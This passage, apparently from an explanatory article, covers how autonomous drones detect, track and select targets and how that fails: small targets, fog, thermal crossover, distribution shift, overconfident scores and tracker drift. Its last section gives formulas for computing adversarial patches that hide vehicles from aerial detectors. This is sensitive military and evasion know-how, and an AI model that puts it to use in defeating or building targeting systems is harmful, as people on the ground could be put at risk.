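# How Autonomous Drones Fail: Recognition Errors, Attacks on Target Classifiers and Field Reliability

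## How a drone finds, identifies and follows a target

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that performs some part of its task without a person at the controls. The task may be keeping a cyclist in the middle of a video or attacking a vehicle. Most current designs replace the person with computer vision, software that uses images from an onboard camera to work out what is in view and where. Engineers build this software by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, rather than by writing rules for what a truck looks like. Training adjusts these values until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of pictures. Engineers then rely on the network to do as well with new pictures.

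A drone's recognition software often identifies objects correctly, but rain on the lens, an odd viewing angle or an unfamiliar vehicle can cause errors. People have also learned to cause errors deliberately, with printed patterns, dummy vehicles and false sensor signals. The harm an error does depends on how the rest of the aircraft responds, so this section traces the steps from a single camera frame to the motor commands.

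### From the camera to the motors

Most systems of this kind pass information through six stages.

| Stage | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the scene | A stream of images |
| Position estimate | Satellite-navigation signals, motion-sensor readings, sometimes images and a stored map | The drone's position, speed and orientation |
| Detector | One image | Boxes around objects, each with a class label and a score |
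| Tracker | A reference image of one chosen object, and the current image | One box for that object, and a score |
| Distance control | The place and size of that box in the image | A command to turn, climb, or move forward or back |
| Flight controller | The command, and motion-sensor readings | Motor speeds |

Not every drone has all six. A drone that only reports vehicles to its owner doesn't need distance control, and one that homes in on an object its pilot has marked may not need a detector.

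A drone estimates its position mainly from satellite navigation and motion sensors. Since an enemy can jam satellite signals, some drones also compare the ground below with a stored map. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes such systems in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. A drone computes a target's map coordinates from its own position and the direction of its camera, so if its position estimate is off by 50 metres, the target's coordinates are too.

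The detector processes each image separately and draws boxes around the objects it detects. It gives each box a class label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Labels with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily right 90% of the time. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold an engineer has set beforehand.

A tracker has a narrower job. It follows one chosen object from frame to frame, starting from a reference image of that object. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, a study of attacks on drones that follow people, write the operation as

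$$\{(cx_j, cy_j, w_j, h_j, score_j)\}_{j=1}^{M} = F(I_{search} \mid I_{template})$$

where $F$ is the tracking model, $I_{template}$ the reference image and $I_{search}$ the current frame. The model proposes $M$ boxes, each with a centre, a width, a height and a score, and the box with the highest score becomes the output. Highest is a relative matter. If the target has driven behind a barn, some other box still comes out on top, and unless the designer has also set a minimum score, the drone will go after it. Simple trackers hold on to a patch of pixels, which a shadow or a line of trees can change enough to break the hold. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, told the reporter of Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that its networks recognise the vehicle itself as it passes through shade.

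Distance control turns the box into movement. The most common method, as Xie and colleagues describe it, uses nothing but the flat image. The drone turns, slides or climbs until the box sits in the centre of the frame, and moves forward or back until the box is as large as it was in the reference image. Behind this lies the geometry of a pinhole camera, in which an object of real height $H$ at distance $d$ has a height in pixels of

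$$h = \frac{fH}{d}$$

with $f$ the focal length in pixels. Take $f$ = 1,000. A person 1.8 metres tall and ten metres away fills 180 pixels. Suppose the tracker now draws its box around the upper half of the body only, 90 pixels high. The distance control treats this as a person 20 metres away and orders the drone forward. If the box goes on covering half of the person, the drone stops closing in only when that half fills 180 pixels, which happens at five metres. A box of half the proper height has halved the distance.

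The last stage cannot detect such a mistake. Xie and colleagues distinguish an outer loop, which processes images and plans the path, from an inner loop in the flight controller, which keeps the aircraft stable and executes commands. The inner loop has no images to check the commands against, so it executes a command based on a wrong box as precisely as any other. The camera then films the scene from the new position, and the error carries over into the next round.

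Later frames sometimes correct an error. In a trial that the Kyiv Independent describes, a cheap strike drone had to find a parked car using pictures taken by a larger drone. Light rain blurred its camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself and reached the car. An attack drone in its last seconds has no time for such a correction. It also keeps the target centred and flies into it rather than holding a distance, so a sideways error in the box around the target becomes a miss.

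### Names for the errors

Four terms describe most errors in this chain. A missed detection is an object of interest that is in the image but gets no box. A false alarm is a box around something of no interest, such as a rock. A misidentification is a correctly placed box with the wrong label, as when the detector marks a bus as a military truck. Lost lock is a tracker error in which the box no longer sits on the chosen object. The tracker's score may collapse when this happens, which gives a warning. The box may also slide onto a neighbouring object and keep a high score, in which case the error can't be detected from the tracker's own numbers.

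Missed detections and false alarms trade off against each other. Raising the score threshold removes false alarms, but it also removes correct but low-scoring boxes on distant or half-hidden targets. Reducing both errors at once requires a better model or a better image. A box of the wrong size on the right object, as in the example with the half-covered person, fits none of the four terms, but it can also make a drone crash.

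### Following, recognising and choosing

Which error matters most depends on how much of the work a person still does, and the word "autonomous" does not reliably indicate that. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, found that Ukrainian sources often apply the word to any uncrewed vehicle with basic navigation or targeting functions. The US Defense Department reserves "autonomous weapon system" for a system that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It is clearer to specify whether the software follows an object that a person has selected, recognises objects of a given class, or chooses which object to attack.

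Consumer drones routinely follow targets, and Xie and colleagues note that American police departments track people this way. The military form is terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself over the last stretch to a target, usually one that a person has selected. Kyiv Independent calls it fairly standard on Ukraine's FPV (first-person-view) drones, small craft that a pilot steers by live video, and Zhluktenko also says many Ukrainian drones have it. In *Robot war is delayed*, Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko saw no sign of widespread use a year after the first videos appeared in early 2024, and one manufacturer told them that the technology was raw and worked in a mediocre way for almost everyone. CSIS puts the purchase that Ukraine began in 2024 at 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, compared with nearly two million drones built that year. Terminal guidance has clearly spread since then, but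 its extent is hard to judge from the accounts of people who make it or fly with it.

Drones in service can also recognise classes of object, mostly to help a person. CSIS reports that this lets them lock on to equipment at an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in the best conditions, up from 300 metres previously. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* relays an account by Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, of an interceptor that uses recognition during attacks on Russia's Shahed drones. The operator picks a target and orders the strike, and the interceptor flies there, recognises the Shahed and locks on. Fedorov said that the interceptor had passed combat testing in the Kharkiv region and that Ukraine was scaling it up. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade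 use a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat that can single out a specific target, lock on to it and attack with or without a pilot. The report does not specify whether a person or the drone chooses the target.

The software sorts targets into coarse categories. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on footage from cheap analogue cameras can tell a tank from a human, but that nobody has worked out how to tell a soldier from a civilian.

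Target selection by the drone itself is still experimental in 2026. On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, the first civilian deaths from such a system that Ukraine has documented, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes the presumed procedure. An operator programs a flight to a particular site, and on approach the software picks the final object there, for instance a propane tank. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the Molniyas, but no antennas for contact with an operator. None of the roughly six drones in the group transmitted a radio signal. Ukrainian experts who read the drone's code said it showed which kinds of target the software had learned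 to recognise.

The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody steered the drones at the end, but weak evidence that software chose the target, because a drone that flies to a stored point needs no antenna either. The claim that software chose the target rests on the code, and the public has only Ukrainian experts' account of it. The newspaper's reporters photographed the modules in two other wrecks, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three does not appear in their article. Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* adds that the drone hit a wall while trying to reach the station, so it may well have missed any target the software had selected. Ukraine runs its own tests in occupied Crimea. Fedorov has said the devices there attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians.

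A Swedish test in January 2026 showed target selection under more controlled conditions. It used a low-cost loitering munition (a drone that searches an area before it strikes) from the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, with software from the start-up Scaleout Systems. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, detected targets and computed their positions, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds. A person started the system by pressing a button, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe.

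People also set the drone's limits. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human, and Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes a ranking based on the mission's requirements. Once people have fixed the area and the priorities, the drone chooses a target by recognising several classes of object and sorting them. A misidentification can then decide what it attacks, because a tractor that the detector labels as an engineering vehicle goes to the top of the list. The rate of such errors cannot be estimated from one reported success. The mission needed no communication, but that is a weaker result than completing it under jamming, and a standby pilot can help only while some link works. Tom's Hardware notes that the demonstration comes before any NATO procurement order or use in combat.

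### Why recognition moved on board

An FPV pilot needs video from the drone and a channel for sending it commands. Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko give two reasons why pilots lose both shortly before impact. Russian equipment analyses the frequencies of Ukrainian drones and jams them over the last metres to the target. Terrain and the curve of the earth also block the signal when a drone descends towards its target and out of the radio's line of sight. According to Zhluktenko, steep dives by the Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, sometimes break its satellite connection to Starlink. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the picture is still good, so losing the link no longer ends the attack.

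The software guides the drone only at the end of the flight. One operator told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that under jamming a drone may never reach the target, and that he found the software more useful in hills and over long distances. Many units switched to fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin glass cable and have no radio signal to jam. Oleksiy Babenko, director of the manufacturer Vyriy, estimated their range at 10 to 20 kilometres and thought onboard guidance was better suited to longer flights.

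While the link to the drone holds, a pilot who sees it veer towards the wrong vehicle can take over. Once the link is gone, if the drone loses its lock on the target, the error stays uncorrected unless the onboard software detects it.

### What fits on a small drone

A drone that loses its link also loses access to a data centre's computing power. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that a more capable model needs a heavier, more expensive chip that uses more power. Running the model remotely avoids the extra weight but depends on a connection that an enemy can jam. GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before systems as capable as today's best general-purpose models fit on most drones. It adds that large models are also too slow for many of a drone's tasks, so fitting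 them on board would not be enough.

A drone needs to process images quickly because it keeps moving while it does so. In February 2026 Scaleout described a demonstration flown in snow at −18 °C. The drone ran YOLOv8 Nano, a small version of a freely available detector, on an Nvidia board that hobbyists can buy. According to the company, the system processed 30 frames a second with a delay of about 30 milliseconds, while the drone flew at around 20 metres a second. At that speed, the drone travels about 0.7 metres between frames and 0.6 metres during the delay. If a larger model took one second to process each image, the drone would travel 20 metres before the result was ready.

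Ukrainian firms have mostly accepted small models and tried to take advantage of their size. According to CSIS, the industry trains small networks on small datasets, so the networks run on inexpensive chips and engineers can retrain them quickly as the battlefield changes. The Kyiv Independent puts the cost of The Fourth Law's module at roughly 70 dollars. The drawback is that such a model recognizes fewer kinds of objects. If its training covered only a short list of military vehicles, it has no class for a fire engine and can only fail to detect one or give it a label from the list.

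The camera further limits the range at which a drone can recognise a target. With the focal length of the earlier example, a six-metre vehicle covers 12 pixels at 500 metres and three at two kilometres. This is consistent with a manufacturer's complaint in Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko's article that FPV cameras are too poor to recognise targets at 500 metres. It also suggests that CSIS's two-kilometre figure applies to drones with longer lenses.

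### What an attacker knows

Researchers classify deliberate attacks on these models by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute exactly how a change in the image alters the output. A black-box attack is designed without that knowledge. It often relies on transfer, which means that an attack designed for one model or setting also works in another.

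Xie and colleagues first assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the tracker. They defended this as realistic because an attacker can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it. They also assumed that the attacker could collect videos of drones following people, though not necessarily videos of the place or person in the eventual attack. They then checked whether attacks designed for one openly available tracker also worked on others, and tested their attack on three commercial drones as black boxes.

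Real cases can fall between black-box and white-box attacks. Kyiv Independent reports that much of Ukraine's drone vision builds on free software such as YOLOv8, so an opponent who lacks the retrained version can still study the public model it came from. Ukrainian makers encrypt their onboard software to slow down such work, according to CSIS. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone had no encryption, according to Ukrainian officials cited by Meduza, and anyone who recovers a module like that intact has much of the information needed for a white-box attack.

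## Recognition errors that need no attacker

Detectors and trackers make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. The target may be too small in the image, half hidden, or unlike anything in the training pictures. Judging an attack requires knowing how often the detector fails without it. If a detector misses four trucks in ten on a foggy day, and six in ten when a printed pattern is used, the pattern has added only two misses in ten.

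### Pixels on the target

The higher a drone flies, the fewer pixels a vehicle covers. The camera from the earlier example has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which gives a 90-degree field of view if its image is 2,000 pixels wide. When it points straight down from 100 metres at a car 4.5 metres long, the car is 1,000 × 4.5 / 100 = 45 pixels long in the image. From 400 metres, the car is about 11 pixels long.

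Many detectors shrink the image before they process it. The network in *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025), for instance, takes images of 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking an image from 2,000 pixels wide to 640 divides every length in it by about three.

| Altitude | Ground per pixel in the full image | Car in the full image | Car after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
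| 100 m | 10 cm | 45 × 18 pixels | 14 × 6 pixels |
| 400 m | 40 cm | 11 × 5 pixels | 4 × 1 pixels |

Researchers set different size limits for difficult objects. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), which introduces the CODrone dataset of drone images, marks anything smaller than 32 by 32 pixels as hard. The YOLO-FEDER study left objects below 16 by 16 pixels out of one of its error analyses. The car at 400 metres is below both limits even before the image is shrunk.

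*Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) uses a formula for the image width that a detector needs:

$$\hat{p} = 2h \tan\left(\frac{\hat{\phi}}{2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{rec}{obj}}$$

Here $h$ is the altitude, $\hat{\phi}$ the field of view, $rec$ the smallest number of pixels on which recognition works and $obj$ the area of the object. The part before the root is the width of ground in view, and the root is the number of pixels needed per metre. To put 1,024 pixels (32 by 32) on a car of 8.1 square metres, the image needs 11.2 pixels per metre. It must therefore be about 2,250 pixels wide at an altitude of 100 metres and 9,000 at 400. A longer lens allows a smaller image but covers less ground. The software can also cut the image into tiles and run the detector on each one, but this takes more time.

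Recent detectors are still much worse at detecting small objects than large ones. On drone images, including some taken at dusk, at night, in fog and in rain, the detector in *LiG-DETR* (2026) reached an average precision of 57.1% on large objects, 39.2% on medium ones and 16.5% on small ones. Average precision combines precision, the share of a detector's boxes that are right, with recall, the share of real objects it finds, over all score thresholds. A perfect detector would reach 100%. A rival model, Dome-DETR-L, did slightly better on small objects, at 18.9%, but much worse on large ones.

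Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which counts a box as right only if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box of width $w$ sits $s$ pixels too far to one side, the overlap is $(w-s)/(w+s)$. A two-pixel error therefore leaves an overlap of 0.91 for a box 45 pixels wide but 0.33 for a box 4 pixels wide, which is below a common threshold of 0.5. But the error is also large on the ground, since two pixels in the shrunken image from 400 metres correspond to 2.5 metres, more than the width of the car.

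Altitude seems to cause recognition errors mostly by reducing the number of pixels an object covers. *TDBench* (2025) raised a simulated camera from 5 to 150 metres at constant image resolution, and the accuracy of general-purpose vision models mostly fell. *WildBox* (2026) found no such fall in the share of animals detected in real savanna footage taken from 3 to 80 metres. Its drones had up to fourfold zoom, and the median animal measured 130 pixels. Estimates of the animals' position and size in three dimensions got worse with altitude, however, so a drone may detect an object and still misjudge where it is.

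### Angle, blur and partial cover

Most general-purpose models learn from photographs taken at ground level. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) argues that such models learn to recognise cars by their wheels and buildings by their facades, neither of which is visible from straight above. Adding "aerial view of" to the text instructions did not close the gap between ground-level and aerial performance. According to the survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), one well-known detector loses 50% of its accuracy on drone images compared with ground-level pictures. That figure combines the effects of angle and size, because people in drone images are also much smaller.

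Motion blur depends on how far the image moves while the shutter is open. If the shutter is open for a hundredth of a second, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 20 centimetres, which shifts the image by two pixels from an altitude of 100 metres. Turning at 60 degrees a second blurs the image far more, because the camera rotates by 0.6 degrees in the same time and the image shifts by about ten pixels. That much blur softens the outline of a car 45 pixels long, but it smears a car 11 pixels long over nearly its own length.

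Trees, roofs and other vehicles can hide part of a target, so the detector has to recognize it from the part still visible. Test results can make this look easier than it is, because datasets may leave out the hardest cases. The CODrone dataset excludes objects that were more than 80% hidden, as well as frames with noticeable motion blur, which were removed by hand. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but a drone in flight will still encounter blurred frames and mostly hidden objects.

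### Fog, snow and heat

Fog scatters light, which lowers contrast and blurs edges. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) describes how dense fog in images taken from high up blurs objects until parts of the background resemble them. The detector then produces false alarms as well as missed detections. Smoke affects ordinary cameras similarly, but it drifts in patches, so a target can disappear and reappear within seconds.

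In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of weather in a simulated city. They trained six copies of one detector, one on clear images and one each on images dominated by rain, snow, fog, dust and falling maple leaves. They tested all six on three sets of images that mixed several kinds of weather. They scored the copies by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

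The copy trained on clear images scored 0.68 in clear weather and 0.41, 0.31 and 0.15 on the mixed sets. In the worst set it found 14% of the objects, and only 16% of its boxes were right. The copies trained on bad weather scored 0.31 or 0.32 on that set, so the kind of bad weather used in training made little difference. The team restricted each copy to one condition to bring out the effect. A manufacturer would normally mix conditions, so the fall from 0.68 to 0.15 probably overstates the drop for a well-prepared detector. The snow was also simulated, and real snow on a lens may affect recognition differently.

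*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) tested how well models detect other drones in artificial fog. Models trained only on clear images had the lowest accuracy, and their accuracy varied most between fog densities. Cleaning up the images with software beforehand helped, but did not restore clear-weather accuracy. The largest improvement came from including foggy images in the training at all.

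Thermal cameras record heat radiation, so they work at night and show a warm engine clearly against cool ground. But they need a difference in temperature. Metal and soil warm and cool at different rates, so a parked vehicle and the ground around it can reach the same temperature, typically in the morning and again in the evening. During this thermal crossover, the vehicle blends into its surroundings. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a YOLOv8 detector's error rate rose from 0.377 to 0.653 when crossover was present. It rose from 0.494 to 0.718 when other objects were moving in the background. The targets were drones rather than vehicles, and these conditions partly coincided with other difficulties, so temperature alone may not account for the whole rise.

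### Distribution shift

Part of the accuracy loss described above comes from distribution shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and those it receives in use. Fog also removes information from an image, but that can't explain the whole loss, because training on bad weather recovered some of the accuracy on the same degraded images.

A change of region alone can cause recognition errors. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained four detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn in New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah. The detectors reached an average precision between 53.1% and 63.2%, where a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least 0.5. Detectors trained on Utah photographs did at least 25.7% better on the same test. Target size cannot explain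 the gap, because both sets show 12.5 centimetres of ground per pixel, which makes a 4.5-metre car 36 pixels long in either. The New Zealand photographs mostly show cars on urban roads, while the Utah ones include many off-road vehicles on sand and rock.

Fang and colleagues then generated artificial images in the style of Utah and trained the detectors on them, which raised the scores to between 68.8% and 75.4%. Other methods for adapting a detector to a new region did not reliably help. Three published methods that use no labelled images from the new region lowered the score of one of the four detectors from 53.1% to between 29.0% and 49.2%.

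The loss is sometimes much smaller. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested surface-landmine detectors on images that differed from the training set. All of them lost accuracy, but the most robust fell only from 0.880 to 0.799, where 1 is a perfect score. The design of the network mattered more than its size. A single accuracy figure from familiar images is therefore a poor way for a drone buyer to compare two detectors, because the one with the higher figure may lose more accuracy in a new place.

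Detectors can also learn misleading cues from their training pictures. If nearly all the cars in those pictures stand on asphalt, the detector learns to treat asphalt as evidence of a car. It may then miss a car in a field or mistake a container beside a road for one. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much surroundings matter, using 5,453 AI-generated aerial pictures in nine kinds of scene. Three types of detector were each trained separately on three real datasets, then run on these pictures. Accuracy was below average in urban scenes for all nine combinations of detector and dataset, and in industrial scenes for seven.

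Adding a few thousand real pictures of the weak scenes to the training set raised average precision by up to 13.4 percentage points. In a comparison on one of the datasets, adding the same number of pictures chosen without regard to those weaknesses made two of the three detectors worse in most scenes. This is consistent with detectors relying on the background but doesn't prove it, since a city also has more clutter and more objects that look like a car from above. The 13.4-point gain was also measured on generated pictures, so the gain on real ones may differ.

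Lack of variety in training footage is a bigger problem for military drones than lack of volume. Ukraine has collected more than two million hours of combat video since February 2022, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, but much of it comes from cheap analogue cameras. More hours of similar video would do little to prepare a detector for a new camera or an unfamiliar region.

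### Calibration

A fall in accuracy would be less dangerous if the confidence scores fell with it. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match its record, so that 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 are right. In general,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

To measure how far a detector is from this, engineers sort its boxes into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its boxes that are right:

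$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert acc_b - conf_b \rvert$$

$n_b$ is the number of boxes in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of boxes, $acc_b$ is the share of boxes in the group that are correct, and $conf_b$ is their average score. The result, the expected calibration error, is zero for a perfectly calibrated detector. Engineers can reduce it by using a set of labelled images to rescale the scores, but the correction only works for similar images.

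Unfamiliar images can get high scores because many classifiers divide a total of one among a fixed list of labels, even when none of the labels fits. If an object resembles a missile launcher a little more than it resembles anything else on the list, "missile launcher" may get nearly all of the total. A separate check can reject unfamiliar images before anyone relies on the score.

The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks about it by Major General Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The program first worked with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then had to use data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles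 from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data.

Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried the opening of the article in a news digest that December, which dates the story but adds no detail. Defense One does not name the program, give the number of images or define "accurate". It is also unclear whether 90% was the average score, but if it was, the calibration error was at least 0.65. The Air Force does not appear to have published a report of the test, and later retellings rely on the same remarks. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed between the two sets of data, so outsiders can't tell which change caused the errors. The story is credible, since changing from an oblique to a vertical view is known to cause errors, but 25% and 90% are a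 general's round figures and are not reliable as measurements.

### When real targets are rare

Even a detector with good accuracy and sensible scores can produce mostly false alarms, if there is little to find. Suppose that a drone flies over 200 objects, of which one is a real target. Its detector finds 95% of real targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. On average it will mark 0.95 real targets and 1.99 other objects, so the share of alarms that are right is

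$$\frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 199} = \frac{0.95}{2.94} \approx 0.32$$

Suppose a drone's detector flags 99% of targets and 1% of other objects. If one of the 200 objects in a search area is a target, about one alarm in three will be right. If 100 of the 200 were targets, 99% of the alarms would be right. Test sets often contain a much higher share of targets than the areas drones search, so test results look better than field results will.

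Fewer than 1% of Fang and colleagues' Utah images contain a vehicle. They captioned the images with BLIP2, a general captioning model from 2023, and counted every caption with the word "car" as an alarm. The captions mentioned a car in 52.38% of the images that had one, but only 7.18% of the alarms were right. BLIP2 is much worse than a detector built for the purpose. Still, a program that never reported a car would be right on more than 99% of these images, so plain accuracy is a poor measure when targets are rare.

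Waiting for several frames to agree helps remove false alarms caused by flicker and noise, because these errors vary from frame to frame. It helps much less with a rock that has the outline of a truck, because the rock will look like a truck in the next frame too. Viewing the object from another side is a better test, if the drone has time to fly there.

A person can also check the alarms. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on a US test in which software alone had a precision of 44% and people alone about 85%. When the software showed people where to look, precision rose above 95%, and the work took about an hour instead of more than five. This suits an analyst at a desk, but nobody can check the alarms of a drone that has lost its link in the last seconds before a strike.

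### How a tracker loses its target

A tracker can carry a mistake from one frame to the next, unlike a detector, which processes each image separately. Suppose a drone is following a grey van and a second grey van pulls up beside it. The first van normally matches the tracker's reference image best, but if it turns or drives into shade, the second may match better for a few frames, and the tracker's box moves to it. Many trackers search only near the last box to save computing time, so the next search starts from the wrong van. Some also update the reference image during the flight, because a target's appearance changes as the drone approaches. If the tracker updates it while the box is on the second van, the reference becomes a picture of that van, and the match score can stay high for the rest of the flight even though the tracker is following the wrong target.

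A tracker can also lose a target that passes behind cover, even with no lookalike nearby. A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second that spends three seconds behind a row of trees can reappear 30 metres away. With the camera of the earlier example at 100 metres, that is a shift of 300 pixels, which may put the vehicle outside the tracker's search area. Meanwhile, a tracker without a minimum score may have sent the drone after a bush or a shadow.

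*Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026), a study of drones that track other drones, found these failures in a recent tracker designed to resist them. The tracker sometimes followed the wrong object when several looked alike, and sometimes failed to find a target again after a long absence. Strong motion blur and targets only a few pixels across also caused errors. According to the study, the tracker works in most cases, but the examples given don't show how often each error occurs.

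*Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026) tested tracking on a small commercial drone that followed a person. One existing system stopped the drone when the person stayed behind cover, and so lost them. Another tried to fly around the obstacle but chose the wrong path. The paper's own system found the person again and was not misled by a second person nearby, though the first wore black and the second wore red, which made them fairly easy to tell apart. These were demonstrations rather than a count of successes over many flights.

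A drone in a terminal dive can't stop and wait as a hovering drone can, and what it hits depends on where the tracker places its box. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes combat footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. This could happen without anyone placing the debris there as a decoy. Tracker drift is a likely explanation, but a steering fault could look the same on video, and the footage doesn't show the tracker's boxes or scores.

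## Printed patterns that hide vehicles from aerial detectors

Detectors miss vehicles in fog, from high up and in unfamiliar places. An adversarial patch is meant to cause the same error deliberately, for a particular vehicle. It is a printed pattern that a computer has optimised to make a vision model err when the pattern is in view. Against aerial detectors, the patch usually lies on a car's roof or on the ground around it. Most of the car stays visible, and a person viewing the image would see a car with a brightly patterned square on top.

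Researchers disagree about how well printed patches work outdoors. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put patches on the roofs of real cars and lowered a detector's scores for them by up to 80%. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, filmed a patched Jeep in the Californian desert and found no frame in which the patch worked. Much of this disagreement comes from how the two teams computed their patches.

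### Computing the pattern

Making a patch is similar to training a detector, except that the attacker adjusts the colours of the patch instead of the network, and aims for a wrong output. With full access to the model, a program can calculate how changing the colour of each pixel in the patch would affect the detector's score for the car. It changes all the pixels slightly to lower the score, and repeats this thousands of times.

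Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. It gives every box an objectness score, which is its estimate that the box contains any object at all. Their program minimised the loss

$$L_i(P) = \max(\hat{S}_i) + \delta \cdot NPS(P) + \gamma \cdot TV(P)$$

where $P$ is the patch and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set of objectness scores the detector produces for training image $i$ with the patch in it. The first term is the highest of these scores. If the highest score is below the detector's threshold, no box survives, so the program can concentrate on that one. Once it has pushed the score down, another box has the highest score and becomes the next to be attacked.

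The other two terms keep the pattern printable and visible to a camera. $NPS$, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce:

$$NPS(P) = \sum_{u,v} \min_{c \in C} \lVert p_{u,v} - c \rVert_2$$

Here $p_{u,v}$ is the colour of the pixel at position $(u,v)$ and $C$ is the set of printable colours. $TV$, the total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

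$$TV(P) = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sum_{k} \sqrt{a_k^2 + b_k^2}$$

where $k$ runs over red, green and blue, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the differences in that colour between a pixel and its next neighbour across and its next neighbour down. A pattern like confetti has a high total variation and one of broad blotches a low one. The weights $\delta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the program cares about each penalty. Du and colleagues had used the same loss with the same weights.

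The penalty for fine detail also makes the attack stronger, up to a point. Woo and Lee tried several values of $\gamma$ on a pattern around the car. Without the penalty, the pattern lowered the objectness score by 33% on average. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to about 80%, but a very strong one made the pattern almost a uniform colour, and the reduction fell to 47%. A moderate penalty probably helps because blotches survive image resizing better than fine speckles do. These tests were digital, with no printer or camera.

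A patch that a program has fitted to one photograph may not work on any other. Attackers deal with this by averaging over simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation. At each step the program pastes the patch into a different training image and changes its size, angle, brightness and contrast at random. What it minimises is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,t}\left[\max \hat{S}_i(t(P))\right] + \delta \cdot NPS(P) + \gamma \cdot TV(P)$$

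where $t$ is a random transformation and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over images and transformations. A pattern that works from only one angle scores badly on this average. The price is a compromise, because the pattern that does best across many views is rarely the strongest one for any of them.

Adding simulated rain, snow and fog to the training images has not clearly helped. On pictures of a street, Du and colleagues' roof patch reduced objectness by 71% when trained without simulated weather and by 60% when trained with it. Woo and Lee saw the same pattern and concluded that weather training is unnecessary. But in all their layouts, the patches trained with weather lowered the detector's average precision more than those trained without it, in both clear and bad weather.

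The penalty for unprintable colours usually relies on a generic colour list. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured a real printer instead. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, which came out 46% less vivid on average than specified. They then computed one patch from the measured colours and another from an evenly spaced theoretical palette, with all other settings equal.

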